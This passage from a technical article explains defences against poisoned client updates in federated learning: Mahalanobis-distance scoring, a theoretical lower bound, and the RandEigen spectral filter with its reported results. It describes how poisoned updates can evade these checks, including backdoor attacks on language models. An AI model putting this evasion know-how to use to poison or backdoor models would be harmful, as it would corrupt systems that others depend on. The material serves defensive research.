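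The limit applies only if the poison doesn't affect the covariance estimate. If it does, masking keeps the score of identical poisoned updates below 9 when ε = 10%. That is under the three-coordinate threshold of 9.35, so the attacker can move the average any distance without being flagged.

Poisoned updates can look more typical than honest ones. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) proves that a malicious gradient can lie closer to the true average than an honest gradient and have a higher cosine similarity to it. Suppose an attacker shifts each of d uncorrelated coordinates by z standard deviations. The malicious update's D² is z²d, while honest clients average d, so it scores below the honest average whenever z is less than 1. With z = 0.9, d = 1,000 and ε = 10%, the average still moves by 0.1 × 0.9 × √1,000 = 2.8 standard deviations.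 An attacker can try to stay within the normal range by adding a penalty to its training objective, as in ARIBA's harder tests.

### A limit for any defence

Better detection can't remove all of this influence when honest clients differ. Gaucher and colleagues describe the differences between clients with two numbers, G and B. At any model, the average squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their mean is at most G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the mean honest gradient. At the best model for the honest clients, g is zero. But if f of the n clients are malicious, then for any algorithm there are loss functions for which the final model has

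‖g‖² ≥ (G²/4) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

With ten malicious clients out of 50 and B = 0, the remaining gradient can be at least 0.29G long. With B² = 2, this rises to 0.5G. The share of malicious clients that any algorithm can tolerate is at most 1/(2 + B²), which is half when B = 0 and a quarter when B² = 2. These are worst cases, so a particular round may go better. But they show that the differences between honest clients that cause false alarms also make malicious updates harder to detect.

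### Removing updates along the direction of greatest variance

Spectral filtering targets poison that moves the average, rather than measuring how unusual each update is across all coordinates. To move the average by δ, a fraction ε of clients must deviate by about δ/ε in the same direction, which adds about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance along that direction. A large shift in the average therefore produces a large variance, which the server can find without inverting a covariance matrix.

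In the example with 1,000 coordinates, suppose honest updates have a variance of 1 in every direction and a tenth of the clients send copies of such updates shifted by 33 standard deviations along one direction. The variance along that direction is then about 99. With 50 clients, chance alone produces a sample variance of about 30 in the most variable direction, so the poison still stands out. Along the shifted direction, the poisoned updates lie about 30 standard deviations from the overall mean and the honest ones about 3.

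Earlier versions of the filter needed a threshold based on the variance of clean updates, and their running time grew at least with the square of d. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, removed both requirements with an algorithm called RandEigen. It takes five steps:

1. It projects the updates at random onto about 100 ln d dimensions, or roughly 1,250 for a network with 262,000 parameters.
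2. It finds the direction of greatest variance by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the covariance matrix.
3. It measures how far each update lies from the mean along that direction.
4. It removes each update with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance, so the furthest update always goes.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the largest variance stops changing, 2nε passes are complete or no more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain.

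The server then averages the original versions of the remaining updates.

### What the filter guarantees

Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of honest updates. Lee and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the distance between the filtered average and the honest average is at most

β√λ, with β = √20 · (2/ε + 2)

The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas the shift that a Mahalanobis threshold allows grows with √d. But the bound's constant, β, is large. For ε = 5%, it is about 188, which the Mahalanobis limit, εr, would exceed only above about 14 million coordinates. β also grows as ε falls, although fewer attackers should do less harm, so the formula probably overstates the damage in practice.

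The proof assumes that ε is below 1/12 and that the honest updates are stable, meaning that removing up to a fraction 5ε of them changes their mean and variance only slightly in any direction. Uneven data weaken the guarantee by raising λ. In the hospital example, λ is 11.24 instead of 1, so the bound is more than three times as loose.

The filter would also tend to remove the children's hospitals, because the updates vary most along the direction that separates the two groups. By a rough calculation, the first pass would remove about eight of the ten children's hospitals and eight of the 40 general ones. Even with 50 honest clients that all had similar data, it would remove about a third of them, since every update away from the mean has some chance of removal.

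### Cost and results

In Lee and colleagues' image tests with 100 clients, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for two earlier filters, which had to split the updates into chunks of 1,000 coordinates to run. With no attack, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

With 20% malicious clients, more than the theory allows, RandEigen cut the success rate of a targeted attack on MNIST from 100% to 10%, and of a backdoor attack on a language model from 100% to 6.6%. Under an untargeted attack designed to defeat the earlier filters, accuracy on MNIST fell to about 10% with those filters but was 93.4% with RandEigen. RandEigen remained effective with up to 33% malicious clients. Lee and colleagues note that the poisoned gradients in many such attacks are much longer than clean ones, which makes them easier to detect.

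In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) tested RandEigen on subtler differences. They fine-tuned language models with 30 clients, some of which trained on text with a hidden statistical watermark. These clients were honest, but their updates differed slightly from the rest.

| Watermarking clients | Share of them that passed the filter | Ordinary clients among those removed |
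|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 3.5% | 48.2% |
| 5 of 30 | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| 9 of 30 | 9.9% | 50.1% |

The filter found most of the unusual clients, but about half of the clients it removed were ordinary. That implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 6% with two watermarking clients and 39% with nine. The model's loss rose by at most 0.34%, so the false alarms did little harm here. When the ordinary clients also trained on machine-written text and the watermark added no bias, the filter did little better than removing clients at random. It passed 60% of the watermarking clients, and 93% of the clients it removed were ordinary.

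### Poison that each method detects

The table compares the two methods when a tenth of the clients send the same poisoned update. The covariance matrix used for the Mahalanobis scores excludes the poisoned updates, but the variances include them.

| Poisoned update | Mahalanobis distance | Spectral filter |
|---|---|---|
| B = (1.2, −1.2), two correlated parameters | Flags it: D² = 28.8, threshold 9.21 | Misses it: variance 0.35 along B, 1.71 along (1, 1) |
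| 33 standard deviations in one of 1,000 equal directions | Accepts it: D² = 1,089, threshold 1,089.5 | Finds it: variance 99, against 0.9 in other directions |
| A = (2, 2), two correlated parameters | Accepts it: D² = 4.21, threshold 9.21 | Finds its direction, but honest updates scatter widely there too |

The spectral filter misses B because B has little effect on the average. A tenth of the clients move the average by only 0.17, while honest updates have a standard deviation of 1.38 in their widest direction. Whether such a small shift matters depends on the model. A backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change may need only a small shift, and the Mahalanobis distance detects this kind of backdoor better than the spectral filter does.

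SPECTRE, which combines whitening with a search for excess variance, can in principle detect both B and the concentrated shift in 1,000 dimensions. But it needs a reliable covariance matrix, and one round of 50 clients is too few to estimate one in 1,000 coordinates. RandEigen avoids that requirement because it needs only the direction of greatest variance. Neither method reliably detects an update like A, which follows the honest pattern and moves the average only a little. Lee and colleagues exclude attacks that work through small changes in each round from the scope of their defence.
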